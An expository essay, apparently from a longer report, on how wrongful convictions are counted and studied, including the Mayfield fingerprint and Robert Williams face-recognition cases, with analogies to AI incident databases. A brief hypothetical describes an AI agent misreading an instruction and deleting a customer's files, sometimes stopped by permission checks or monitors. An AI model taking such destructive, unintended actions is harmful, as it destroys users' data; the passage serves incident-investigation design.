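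### One sergeant, one laboratory and one post office

In 2022 the registry recorded 105 exonerations for drug crimes, and 99 of them came from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Ronald Watts, a Chicago police sergeant, and fellow officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. The discovery of what they did has led to more than 200 exonerations. There was only one more in 2024, but that is not evidence of whether policing in Chicago had improved.

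The cluster also affected the national figures on causes. Arizmendi's *Record High Exonerations in 2022* reports official misconduct in at least 195 of that year's 233 exonerations, or 84 percent. The share was 77 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, when few of the Watts cases remained.

Another cluster came from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The prosecutor's conviction integrity unit discovered that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory results showed that the substances they had were not illegal drugs. Over the four years to 2016, courts cleared nearly 200 defendants, according to the registry's report on 2024, or nearly 140, according to its report on 2025. A county that never compares its guilty pleas with its laboratory results would have no such cluster, even if it had convicted just as many innocent people.

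The number of exonerations recorded in a place depends heavily on who is looking for wrongful convictions there. Innocence organizations or conviction integrity units took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations in the first count for 2024. All 15 of Pennsylvania's came from Philadelphia, where the District Attorney's unit worked on eight of them, but the rest of the state has probably convicted innocent people too. The National Registry of Exonerations also ranks counties by exonerations per head. The national average was 1.11 per 100,000 people in July 2025. A high rank may mean that a county makes more errors, or that it has more people finding them.

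In the British data, one scandal greatly changes how common different causes of wrongful conviction appear. The UK Miscarriages of Justice Registry has 420 cases from England and Wales, and 97 of them belong to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted branch managers over losses that faulty accounting software had created. Toglia and colleagues found inadequate disclosure of evidence in 35 percent of the 420 cases and official misconduct in 28 percent. Without the Post Office cases, misconduct is the more common of the two, at 36 percent compared with 18 percent for inadequate disclosure.

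A low count can mislead too. None of the 15 Dutch cases in a European registry is recorded as involving official misconduct, compared with 17.4 percent of cases across the registry. Toglia and colleagues suggest that Dutch officials may behave better, that 15 cases may be too few to show a pattern, or that the registry's public sources may not report misconduct.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

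To estimate how often courts convict innocent people, researchers need a group of convictions in which they can expect to find most of the errors, or another way to account for undiscovered errors. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) chose death sentences because lawyers and courts examine those cases unusually closely. By the end of 2004, officials had exonerated only 1.6 percent of the people sentenced to death in the United States since 1973. But many others had their sentences reduced to life in prison, and their cases then got much less attention.

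Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before its end. They estimated that if everyone sentenced to death had remained under that sentence, at least 4.1 percent would eventually have been exonerated. The estimate covers only death sentences, and most criminal cases get far less scrutiny before and after the verdict.

Charles Loeffler and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate how often those ordinary cases end in wrongful convictions by asking people entering Pennsylvania's prisons whether they had committed the crimes they were convicted of. They estimated that about 6 percent of the convictions were wrongful. The method can include cases that nobody has reopened, but it relies on prisoners telling the truth.

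Other estimates are similar. *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, Carrano and colleagues, 2012) cites an Urban Institute study that found wrongful convictions in 5 percent of homicide and sexual assault cases in Virginia between 1973 and 1987. Toglia and colleagues give a range of about 1 to 5 percent for capital cases and estimates of about 11 percent for some groups of cases with DNA evidence. These rates apply to particular crimes, places and periods, and nobody has a reliable rate for American convictions as a whole.

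### Why a factor's share of the errors is not its risk

Even a complete list of wrongful convictions would not show which kinds of evidence are most likely to produce them. Suppose a county convicts 10,000 people. In 8,000 cases the main evidence is an eyewitness, and in 200 it is a jailhouse informant, a prisoner who says the defendant confessed. The other 1,800 cases involve neither and include no wrongful convictions. These figures and those in the table are invented.

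| Invented example | Eyewitness | Informant |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 8,000 | 200 |
| Wrongful convictions | 80 | 20 |
| Risk of error | 1% | 10% |
| Share of all wrongful convictions | 80% | 20% |
| Wrongful convictions discovered | 40 | 2 |
| Share of discovered wrongful convictions | 95% | 5% |

Eyewitnesses account for 80 percent of the errors because the county uses them so often. A conviction that rests on an informant is ten times as likely to be wrong as one that rests on an eyewitness.

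The picture becomes less accurate because some errors are easier to discover than others. In this county, many of the eyewitness cases are rapes with DNA evidence, so tests clear half of the innocent people in those cases. The informant cases rarely have DNA evidence, and only two of the 20 informant errors come to light. Someone who planned reforms from the list of exonerations would see informants in 5 percent of cases and probably address them last.

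Working out the true risk would take the number of convictions of each kind and the number of undiscovered errors. The registry has neither.

### Comparing wrongful convictions with near misses

Gould and colleagues partly got around this problem by comparing 260 wrongful convictions with 200 near misses, in which prosecutors had charged an innocent person but a jury acquitted or the charges were dropped because of that innocence. The Lex Street case fits this description. All 460 cases were violent felonies from 1980 to 2012. To be included, each case needed an official acknowledgment of innocence, which could come from a juror after an acquittal, and evidence of innocence that would convince a reasonable person.

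The registry can show that a factor was present when the courts convicted an innocent person, but Gould and colleagues asked whether the factor was more common in those cases than in cases where the courts caught the error.

Researchers used court documents, news reports and interviews to answer 61 broad questions about each case, and turned the answers into more than 600 variables. They also rated the strength of the evidence on each side. More than 20 variables differed between the two groups. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. They controlled for the type of crime, the period before DNA exonerations, and Illinois, which had a disproportionate number of the wrongful convictions. They also checked whether local scandals, such as problems at Houston's crime laboratory, had distorted the results.

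Ten factors separated the groups. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting and Preventing Wrongful Convictions* lists them in plain terms. An innocent defendant was more likely to end up convicted if:

- the defendant was young;
- the defendant had a criminal record;
- the state had a punitive culture, which the researchers measured by executions per head;
- the prosecution's case was weak;
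- the prosecution withheld evidence;
- someone other than an eyewitness lied;
- an eyewitness made an honest mistake;
- an expert misinterpreted forensic evidence at trial;
- the defense was weak;
- the defense called a family member as a witness.

False confessions are not on the list because they were about as common in the near misses as in the wrongful convictions, as were police errors and informant testimony. Gould and colleagues suggest that these factors bring innocent people into the system but do not determine whether the courts later release them. Lewis's false confession in the Lex Street case fits this pattern. Reforming interrogations could still prevent many wrongful convictions, because it would take effect before anyone filed charges.

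The result for eyewitnesses is also more specific than the registry's code. Misidentifications overall were about equally common in both groups, but honest mistakes were more likely to end in conviction than deliberate lies. Prosecutors on the study's expert panel thought careful questioning can expose a liar's inconsistencies, while a witness who is sincerely wrong is harder to catch.

The most surprising finding was that weak prosecution cases led to more wrongful convictions. The panel attributed this to prosecutors who were already sure of the defendant's guilt and so tried to strengthen a thin case, for example with an informant, or failed to recognize and hand over evidence that undermined it. The scoring rules may also explain part of the result. When researchers rated the state's case, they included evidence that officials had withheld from the defense, so they could rate a case as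 weak even if it had looked strong to the jury.

Gould and colleagues report that their model distinguishes wrongful convictions from near misses nearly 91 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for guessing "wrongful conviction" in every case. They expect the model to identify future cases that are likely to become wrongful convictions, but the study's design does not support that. Every defendant in the study was innocent, and a prosecutor with a live case does not know whether the defendant is. A young defendant with a criminal record and a weak alibi may well be guilty.

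The comparison group also depended on which cases could be found. Near misses were harder to find than wrongful convictions, so the researchers relied heavily on newspaper archives and recommendations from lawyers and scholars. A dismissal that nobody reported had little chance of being included. The study is still much better evidence about what lets an error continue than a list of exonerations alone, because it can rule out factors that are just as common in cases where the error was caught.

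### What the forensic code leaves out

In the study, most of the forensic errors occurred when experts interpreted results or testified about them, and fewer occurred in the testing itself. For example, experts overstated how strongly a result pointed to the defendant, or gave statistics with no basis. Better laboratory procedures would not have prevented these errors, so the finding matters to anyone choosing a fix.

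The registry uses one code for all of these problems, so John Morgan (2023) went back to the cases to see what had gone wrong. *European exonerations*, a 2026 study of wrongful convictions in Europe, credits him with documenting false or misleading forensic evidence in more than 730 registry cases. Morgan sorted the errors by where they arose, such as in the laboratory's report, the claimed match, the testimony, the handling of evidence, or the conduct of lawyers and judges. Each type of error needs a different corrective action, sometimes from a different agency.

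Even a single technique can mislead in different ways. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, another 2026 study, sorted cases by how likely the fingerprint evidence was to be wrong. It put seven in a middle category because the defendant might have had a legitimate reason to be at the scene. In such a case, the examiner may have matched the print correctly, and others may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the match.

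Investigators can learn what to look for from detailed coding of this kind. But Morgan studied exonerations, so his counts do not give the error rate of a forensic technique. To calculate that rate, researchers would also need to know how often examiners used the technique and got the right answer.

### Three databases of AI incidents

AI incidents have no equivalent of an exoneration, an official decision establishing that something went wrong. The public databases instead rely mostly on press reports and other public accounts. Sidhu and colleagues describe three of these databases, which have different rules. The last column of the table applies Gould and colleagues' method to these three, which Sidhu and colleagues do not do.

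| Database | What it includes | Where cases come from | What a Gould-style comparison would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Media reports and public submissions | One set of codes for every case, and a wider search for near misses |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Reputable news media | Near misses that match its harmful incidents, including ones the press never covered |
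| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm | Public accounts and submissions | Events that never became public, and a clear separation of actual from potential harm |

Relying on the press creates much the same problem as in Harris County. A chatbot that gives one celebrity bad advice may lead to dozens of articles, while a screening tool that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants may lead to none, because no applicant can see the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues note that some incidents with diffuse effects come to light only if the people affected report them. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or more reporters may be writing about it.

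The databases also have no obvious unit to count. The registry counts people, so it records the planting of drugs in Chicago as more than 200 exonerations. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether the same failure in many deployments of one AI model is one incident or many. A database that counted deployments would rank causes differently from one that counted models.

### Competing ways to classify an AI incident

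The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes. One, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that caused the problem. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", depending on how sure they are. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a scheme that classifies the harm, separating physical or financial damage from less tangible kinds. Researchers at MIT have two more. One classifies causes by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional and when it happened. The other sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

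The AI incident database's founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently, and Sidhu and colleagues agree that several schemes can be useful because they answer different questions. But nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database, so a chart of AI failures by cause covers only the incidents that someone chose to label. The registry's six factors are crude, but its staff check every case for all of them.

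Technology-based categories also become outdated quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme devised before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Updating the scheme as the technology changes avoids this, but makes it hard to compare one year with another.

### What a comparison of AI incidents would involve

Suppose an AI agent misreads an instruction and tries to delete the wrong files. Sometimes it succeeds, and sometimes a permission check blocks it or an employee notices in time. In a comparison modeled on Gould and colleagues' study, investigators would collect both kinds of case and look for differences in the agent's access, the wording of the request, the time pressure on the employee, and whether anyone was watching. If misread instructions were equally common in both groups, they would help explain why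 the agent tried to delete the wrong files, but not why it succeeded only in some cases.

News reports seldom contain enough detail for this. Coders would need the activity logs that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan call for, along with records of the agent's permissions, recent changes to the system and who approved them. Some of that information may no longer exist, and some may contain users' private data. Legal reporting duties would add cases, but some, such as the EU's rules on serious incidents, do not cover near misses.

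Companies that run AI agents are better placed to supply the comparison group, since their monitoring systems may record the attempts that a safeguard stopped. They may also know how many times an agent performed the same task without trouble, which would let them calculate an error rate that exoneration data cannot provide. But a company that relies only on its monitors will overlook the near misses they cannot detect, so it would also need to check a random sample of unflagged runs.

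## Tunnel vision when a computer proposes the suspect: Brandon Mayfield and Robert Williams

A database can record that an expert matched the wrong fingerprint, but not how the expert came to believe in the match. A common explanation is tunnel vision, which means fixing on one suspect or explanation and reading all later evidence in its favor. The legal scholars Findley and Scott (2006), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, trace it partly to biases that affect everyone:

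- Confirmation bias: people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and explain away the rest.
- Hindsight bias: the error that the Lex Street interviewers tried to guard against.
- Outcome bias: people judge a decision by how it turned out, not by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

Confirmation bias can mislead detectives from the first days of a case. Hindsight and outcome bias affect the people who later review their work. An appeal judge who knows that a jury convicted the defendant may think that the defendant was obviously guilty and that the errors at trial were harmless.

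Institutional pressure also contributes to tunnel vision. Wrongful Convictions Blog's *The Dangers of Tunnel Vision* (2012) describes the murders of two married women in quiet middle-class neighborhoods. Writers on the two cases suggest that arresting the husbands, and sticking to the theory that they were guilty, made the neighbors feel safer. Findley and Scott add that the justice system sometimes teaches tunnel vision openly, as policy. Training interrogators to assume guilt and reject denials would be an example.

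In the cases of Brandon Mayfield and Robert Williams, the suspect came from a computer search rather than a detective's hunch.

### The fourth name on a list of twenty

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators with two usable fingerprints on it in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent images of the prints abroad for help. Eight weeks after the attack, the FBI arrested Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had no part in it. The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), for which the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), interviewed about 70 people.

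An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven points on one of the Spanish prints where a ridge ended or split in two. He then searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. For each database, the program listed up to 20 candidates in order of similarity. Green compared the candidates' prints with the Spanish print by eye and decided that the fourth candidate on one list was the source. He then stopped comparing the others, which was normal practice. At that point he knew only the candidate's identification number and that the print came from a left index finger. The print was Mayfield's, on file from an arrest as a teenager on a charge that was later dropped.

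The Madrid print came from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, whose prints were not in the database. The program still produced a full list, because it returns the most similar prints whether or not the right one is among them. In a database that large, the most similar wrong print can be very similar to the one being searched. Ten features of the Madrid print matched both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers in position and in the number of ridges between them. The OIG concluded that the search had worked as its designers intended.

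If a detective already suspects someone for another reason and the fingerprint then matches, the two facts support each other. But the FBI had heard of Mayfield only because his fingerprint resembled the one in evidence. One fingerprint examiner told the OIG that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved a computer search. He did not say what share of correct identifications also began with a computer search, so his figures don't show how much such a search adds to the risk of error, though they fit the expectation that it adds some.

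### Features that appeared after the suspect did

Green eventually charted 15 points of agreement between the two prints. Ten were the features that did resemble each other. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the OIG and its consultants found little or no support for them in the Madrid print. Green had seen them in blurred areas of the Madrid print after studying Mayfield's clear print, which the OIG calls circular reasoning.

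Green had marked seven features for the computer search, which left a record of what he saw before he looked at Mayfield's print. He then changed five of them, turning splits into endings or moving a point by one ridge, and each change improved the match. Daoud's prints later showed that Green's original reading was right on four of the five. No laboratory rule forbade such changes or required him to explain them.

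Under an FBI rule, a single difference between two prints rules out a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. The whole upper left of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, so Green decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person. But the ridges continued across the gap, and the pressure was the same on both sides. The OIG found each of Green's explanations for the differences plausible on its own, but thought that together they required too many coincidences.

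### Four experts who agreed

John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the match knowing that a colleague had already made it. A unit chief, Michael Wieners, also agreed, although the upper left area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other was concerned about the upper left area, but thinks he may have mentioned it only in passing to Green.

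After the arrest, the court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who also confirmed the match. Some members of an international panel that reviewed the case for the FBI thought that knowing Green's conclusion had biased the verification. The OIG was less sure, because Moses had no FBI colleagues to please and still made the same mistake. But Moses also knew the conclusion he was checking, since he later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error suggests that examiners can make this mistake without pressure from colleagues, but it doesn't show that knowing the earlier conclusion was harmless.

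### How the FBI answered the Spanish objection

On April 13, more than three weeks before the arrest, Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident", although nobody there had yet asked why the Spanish examiners disagreed. The Spanish examiners doubted the same upper left area that had troubled Wieners. Green and Wieners looked again, but the laboratory did not assign anyone new.

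Wieners flew to Madrid on April 21 to explain the match. The FBI's representative there wrote the next day that all the Spanish personnel "seemed satisfied". Spanish officials told the OIG that they had agreed only to look again, and the head of their laboratory assigned three teams to do so. But the FBI repeated its representative's account in the sworn statement it used to obtain the arrest warrant.

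Meanwhile, agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They found nothing that linked him to the bombing. His passport had expired and there was no record of foreign travel, so they considered whether he had used a false name, or had touched the bag in the United States before someone else took it to Spain. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". All of these explanations for the lack of other evidence assumed that the fingerprint match was correct.

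The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match. By April they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more skeptical of the match if Mayfield had not had that background. The OIG concluded that these facts probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, but that the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more.

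On May 19 the Spanish police identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in jail. According to The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, he later received an apology and $2 million.

### A wrong explanation and the wrong repair

The FBI at first blamed the poor quality of the digital image from Spain. It dropped this explanation within days, but the laboratory still checked the 16 earlier identifications it had made from computer searches with digital images. Examiners who did not know the original results confirmed all 16. The OIG pointed out that the image had been good enough, so the check did not address the real causes of the error. It suggested instead choosing cases to recheck from the roughly 1,200 identifications from database searches, especially those that relied on a single print.

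The laboratory also asked the three examiners to explain their error in writing. All three answered that they should have rejected the print as useless, yet the laboratory later used the same print to identify Daoud. The OIG called the procedure "an empty exercise" and recommended that other examiners determine the causes. Investigators of AI incidents take a similar risk when they accept a model's own account of what it did.

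More training would probably not have helped. The three men later passed an outside proficiency test without a mistake and successfully completed an exercise with 1,068 comparisons. The error also passes the substitution test that Hollway and Grunwald proposed for police, since a competent outsider did the same. The OIG therefore concentrated on procedure:

- Examiners should record what they see in the crime-scene print before they study a candidate's print closely.
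- Verifiers should carry out and document a full examination of their own.
- If another laboratory disagrees, the FBI should find out why before it reaffirms the match, and assign new examiners.
- The laboratory should consider a second independent verification when the only link to a suspect is one print from a database search.

### Experiments on fingerprint examiners and mock detectives

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) ran an experiment inspired by the Mayfield case, reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. They recruited five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next year. For each expert, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in 2000. A colleague then showed the expert the same pair, but described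 it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

Only one of the five experts still called the prints a match. Three now said they definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide. Two other experts who had no background information had confirmed all five matches.

Five people is a very small sample, and the study had no control group that re-examined old cases without the misleading story, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The story also pushed the experts away from a match, whereas the FBI's error was to accept one. The result is good evidence that a strong suggestion can change an expert's answer, but it does not show how often that happens in ordinary work.

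A stronger suggestion did not always lead to more errors. In a 2009 experiment on verification, one group of fingerprint specialists received no background, another received a report that suggested conclusions, and a third heard the conclusions of an internationally known examiner who pretended the case was his. The two groups given suggestions made fewer errors than the group with no background, and gave fewer definite answers. The suggestions made them more cautious, which was not the effect critics of the FBI's verification had feared.

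Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, studied an earlier step, in which an examiner decides whether a crime-scene print is clear enough to use. Examiners were more likely to accept a print, even a very poor one, when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone. Knowing that a colleague had accepted the print did not have this effect. Together with the 2009 experiment, this suggests that seeing Mayfield's print may have done more harm than knowing Green's opinion.

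Detectives face a looser task, since they must weigh many kinds of evidence. Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes experiments by O'Brien and Ellsworth in which participants read a police file and named a suspect halfway through. Practically everyone named the obvious one, and they still tended to suspect that person after the second half of the file pointed more strongly to someone else. Asking participants to think of reasons their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias. The experiments were a mild test, because no participant had spent weeks on the case or promised the public an arrest.

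### From a blurry photograph to Robert Williams's arrest

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to Metro Times, the evidence against Williams came from two blurry surveillance photographs. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that a face-recognition search wrongly flagged his driver's license photo. Police put his picture in a photo lineup, obtained a warrant and arrested him in 2020. The ACLU, which represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application. At the time, the city had no policy on police use of face recognition.

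The lineup depended on the face-recognition match, so it was not independent evidence. A face-recognition program finds people who resemble the person in the image. If police put one of them in a lineup, a witness looking for the closest face has a good reason to choose that person, guilty or not. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls the result a "rigged lineup" and attributes every wrongful arrest from face recognition in Detroit to this practice. Detectives can also misjudge how sure the witness is. In experiments on lineups, people interpreted the same words, such as "I'm pretty sure", as more certain when the witness had picked the police's suspect.

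Detroit settled the case in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules, without admitting liability. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or solely on a result followed by a lineup. They may hold a lineup after a face-recognition result only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. Officers receive training on the technology's risks, and the city must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU of Michigan, the federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires examiners and investigators to complete set forms for face-recognition leads, which makes skipped steps easier to notice.

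Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen 91 percent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but there are no figures on whether the remaining searches lead to fewer errors.

### Fifteen known arrests, and probably more

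Counts of known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States vary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* lists at least eight people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, while the ACLU of Georgia counts at least 14. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* described Robert Dillon as the fifteenth.

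More lawsuits have become public since then. In September, Angela Lipps sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals had arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. As with exonerations, the true number of wrongful arrests is unknown, because a case can be counted only if someone learns that police used face recognition. Nobody has published how many arrests followed a correct match.

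Most of the people on these lists are Black, though Dillon is white. In government tests, many face-recognition programs have been less accurate for some groups than for others. The best recent programs show much smaller differences, according to Biometric Update. Better software would reduce false matches, but police could still arrest a lookalike if they treated a match as proof.

A case in Florence, Kentucky, shows the limits of a written policy. According to Alain Vizcay Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy already allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, but a detective relied on a match alone to identify him as a check fraud suspect. Police jailed Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over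 Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hiding irrelevant context has the best support. The experts in the study by Dror and colleagues could not reliably ignore what they had heard, even when instructed to, so it is safer not to tell them. A fingerprint examiner does not need to know a suspect's religion or whether someone has confessed. But the examiner does need to see the suspect's print, which was the main source of bias in the Mayfield case. The remedy for that bias is to record the features of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. Most of Green's later changes to his seven original marks made them worse, which is small but telling evidence for this approach.

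The case for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, has two weaknesses. The 2009 experiment suggests that knowing a colleague's answer can make experts more careful, and a blind verifier would have faced the same ten confusing similarities. Still, blinding gives a laboratory a second opinion that does not depend on the first.

FBI staff proposed one blind check per laboratory report, with decoy prints and with non-matching pairs in up to 10 percent of the packages. The OIG objected that verifiers would recognize the blind check and be less careful with the others. It preferred to scatter non-matching pairs among all verifications and have someone other than the original examiner choose them. One of its consultants doubted that the laboratory could find enough non-matching pairs that were hard to tell apart.

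The evidence for having a reviewer argue the other side is indirect. In O'Brien and Ellsworth's experiment, people questioned their own theory rather than hearing a colleague question it as an assigned task. A colleague assigned to disagree may argue without conviction, and the others may learn to discount the objections. A review of 30 papers on bias in criminal cases found only six that described or tested remedies, and the results were mixed. But the exercise takes little effort and would have suited the Mayfield investigation well. Someone could have asked the agents what they would expect to find if the fingerprint match was wrong. They would have expected no travel, no contacts in Spain and no bomb materials, and they had found none of these.

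### How an incident investigator could make the same mistake

None of these studies deals with AI incidents, but an investigator who uses a computer to search for causes is in much the same position as Green. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, and the investigator asks a language model to read the logs and rank the likely causes. The model can produce a convincing list even if the true cause, such as an engineer's change to a permission setting, left no trace in those logs. The top candidate will fit the logs well because the model chose it for its fit. An investigator who then checks it against the same logs and takes the fit as confirmation has counted one resemblance twice, as Detroit police did with the lineup.

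Before running the search, the investigator can write a timeline and mark the unclear entries. If the investigator interprets an entry differently afterward, they should explain why. A second reviewer can start from the raw logs without seeing the proposed cause. The investigator can also look for support elsewhere, such as the record of recent system changes or interviews with the engineers who made them.

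Unlike the FBI, AI investigators can often rerun the agent with the suspected cause removed. If the agent still deletes the files, that cause was not necessary for the deletion. If it doesn't, a single run proves little, because agents can behave differently from one run to the next. The investigator would need to run the agent many times with the suspected cause and many times without it.

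## How one error causes the next: studies of failed investigations

An FBI examiner made a mistake about Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint, and it led to Mayfield's arrest because the people who checked the examiner's work repeated it. Errors cascade when one mistake causes or conceals the next, so that later checks are not independent. *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures* (Rossmo and Pollock, 2018) traces how errors led to one another in 50 failed investigations. The National Institute of Justice funded the study as part of its research on sentinel event reviews.

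### Fifty failed investigations and 363 causes

Rossmo and Pollock began with 275 candidate cases, including wrongful convictions and crimes that police should have solved but did not. They scored each case from 0 to 5 on how much information was available and on how widely people agreed that the investigation had failed, then kept the 50 cases with the highest average scores. Of these, 43 were wrongful convictions and 45 involved murders.

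Two researchers analyzed each case from public sources such as trial transcripts, official inquiries and news coverage. At least one of them had investigated major crimes. They listed the most important causes, then drew a map with an arrow from each cause to whatever it had brought about or made easier.

The maps contained 363 causes and 383 arrows. A typical case had seven causes, and none had fewer than five or more than twelve. (The National Registry of Exonerations records fewer per case because its codes are broader.) Only 27 percent of the causes led directly to the failure. Half were one step further back, and the rest were more remote.

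Confirmation bias was the most common cause, appearing 37 times, and it was at one end of 122 arrows, about a third of the total. It had about 3.3 arrows per appearance, compared with an average of 2.1 for all causes, so its frequency alone doesn't explain its share of the arrows. Rossmo and Pollock made it the focus of a later article, *Confirmation Bias and Other Systemic Causes of Wrongful Convictions* (2019).

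In one frequent sequence, a shocking murder drew heavy press coverage, and detectives under pressure settled on a suspect too early and stopped considering others. They then failed to collect evidence or misjudged what they had. In 92 percent of the cases, someone misjudged the reliability of a piece of evidence, for example by trusting a dishonest witness.

These counts depend on which cases the researchers chose and how they coded them. The best-documented cases are often those the press covered most, so the selection may exaggerate the role of publicity. The researchers also knew that every investigation had failed, and hindsight may have led them to see bias where detectives had reasonably pursued a strong lead. They admit that "tunnel vision" is a vague term that often includes confirmation bias, yet they coded the two as separate causes. Some arrows may therefore connect two names for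 the same behavior. Like the registry, the study covers only failures, so it cannot show how much each cause raises the risk of failure.

Rossmo and Pollock classed 61 percent of the causes as personal, by which they meant that another detective could have acted differently. A competent colleague might still have made the same mistake, in which case it would pass Hollway and Grunwald's substitution test. The 61 percent figure is therefore compatible with the system-based view of error and does not mean that individuals deserve most of the blame. Rossmo and Pollock themselves think that organizations are best placed to control personal errors.

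### The map of the Michael Morton case

In 1987 a Texas court convicted Michael Morton of murdering his wife. DNA evidence cleared him in 2011, after he had spent almost 25 years in prison. Rossmo and Pollock's map of the case shows seven causes.

The murder took place in a suburb whose residents were proud of its safety, and it attracted so much attention that the district attorney's office became too involved in the investigation. The sheriff's investigators were inexperienced and badly managed, and under this attention they decided too soon that Morton was guilty. The medical examiner also got the time of death wrong, which distorted the timeline. Once the investigators believed Morton was guilty, they read innocent events as signs of guilt and ignored evidence that pointed elsewhere. They did not properly investigate several important leads, and this was the direct cause of the wrongful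 conviction.

A reviewer who looked only at the direct cause might recommend a checklist of leads, but investigators already sure of their suspect could complete it without taking any of the leads seriously. Rossmo and Pollock prefer a review by someone from outside the case, because detectives find it hard to rethink their own work. In England, a senior officer with no previous involvement reviews a murder still unsolved after a certain time. In complex or high-profile cases, that officer comes from another police force. Such a review would not have helped Morton, because the investigators thought they had solved the case. A review would have to happen before charges to catch this kind of error.

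The map's seven causes also leave out the prosecutor's conduct. Ken Anderson withheld evidence that favored Morton, which is one reason the defense could not correct the investigators' mistake. He later served a short jail sentence for contempt of court.

### What a confession does to other evidence

Rossmo and Pollock used case files to work out which errors led to which others. Psychologists have tested one of these links more directly by studying how a confession affects the rest of the evidence.

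In *Confessions That Corrupt* (2012), Saul Kassin, Daniel Bogart and Jacqueline Kerner examined convictions that DNA tests later showed to be wrong. Among the cases with a false confession, 78 percent also had another kind of error. Flawed forensic science was present in 63 percent, a mistaken eyewitness in 29 percent and an informant in 19 percent. When a case had several errors, the confession usually came first.

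We would expect that order if confessions corrupt later evidence, but it does not prove that they do. Detectives with a weak case might press harder for a confession and also accept poor forensic work. The two errors would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

An earlier experiment by Lisa Hasel and Kassin, *On the Presumption of Evidentiary Independence* (2009), is better evidence of causation. Participants watched a staged theft and then viewed a lineup that did not include the thief. Two days later, the experimenters told some of them that a particular person in the lineup had confessed. Among those who had picked someone else, 61 percent changed their identification. Among those who had correctly picked nobody, half chose the confessor when told who had confessed.

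A jury that heard only the second identification would count the confession and the eyewitness as two pieces of evidence, although the witness would only be repeating the confession. The effect may be larger or smaller in real cases, where witnesses have more at stake and may hear about a confession only as a rumor.

### Details that only the culprit could know

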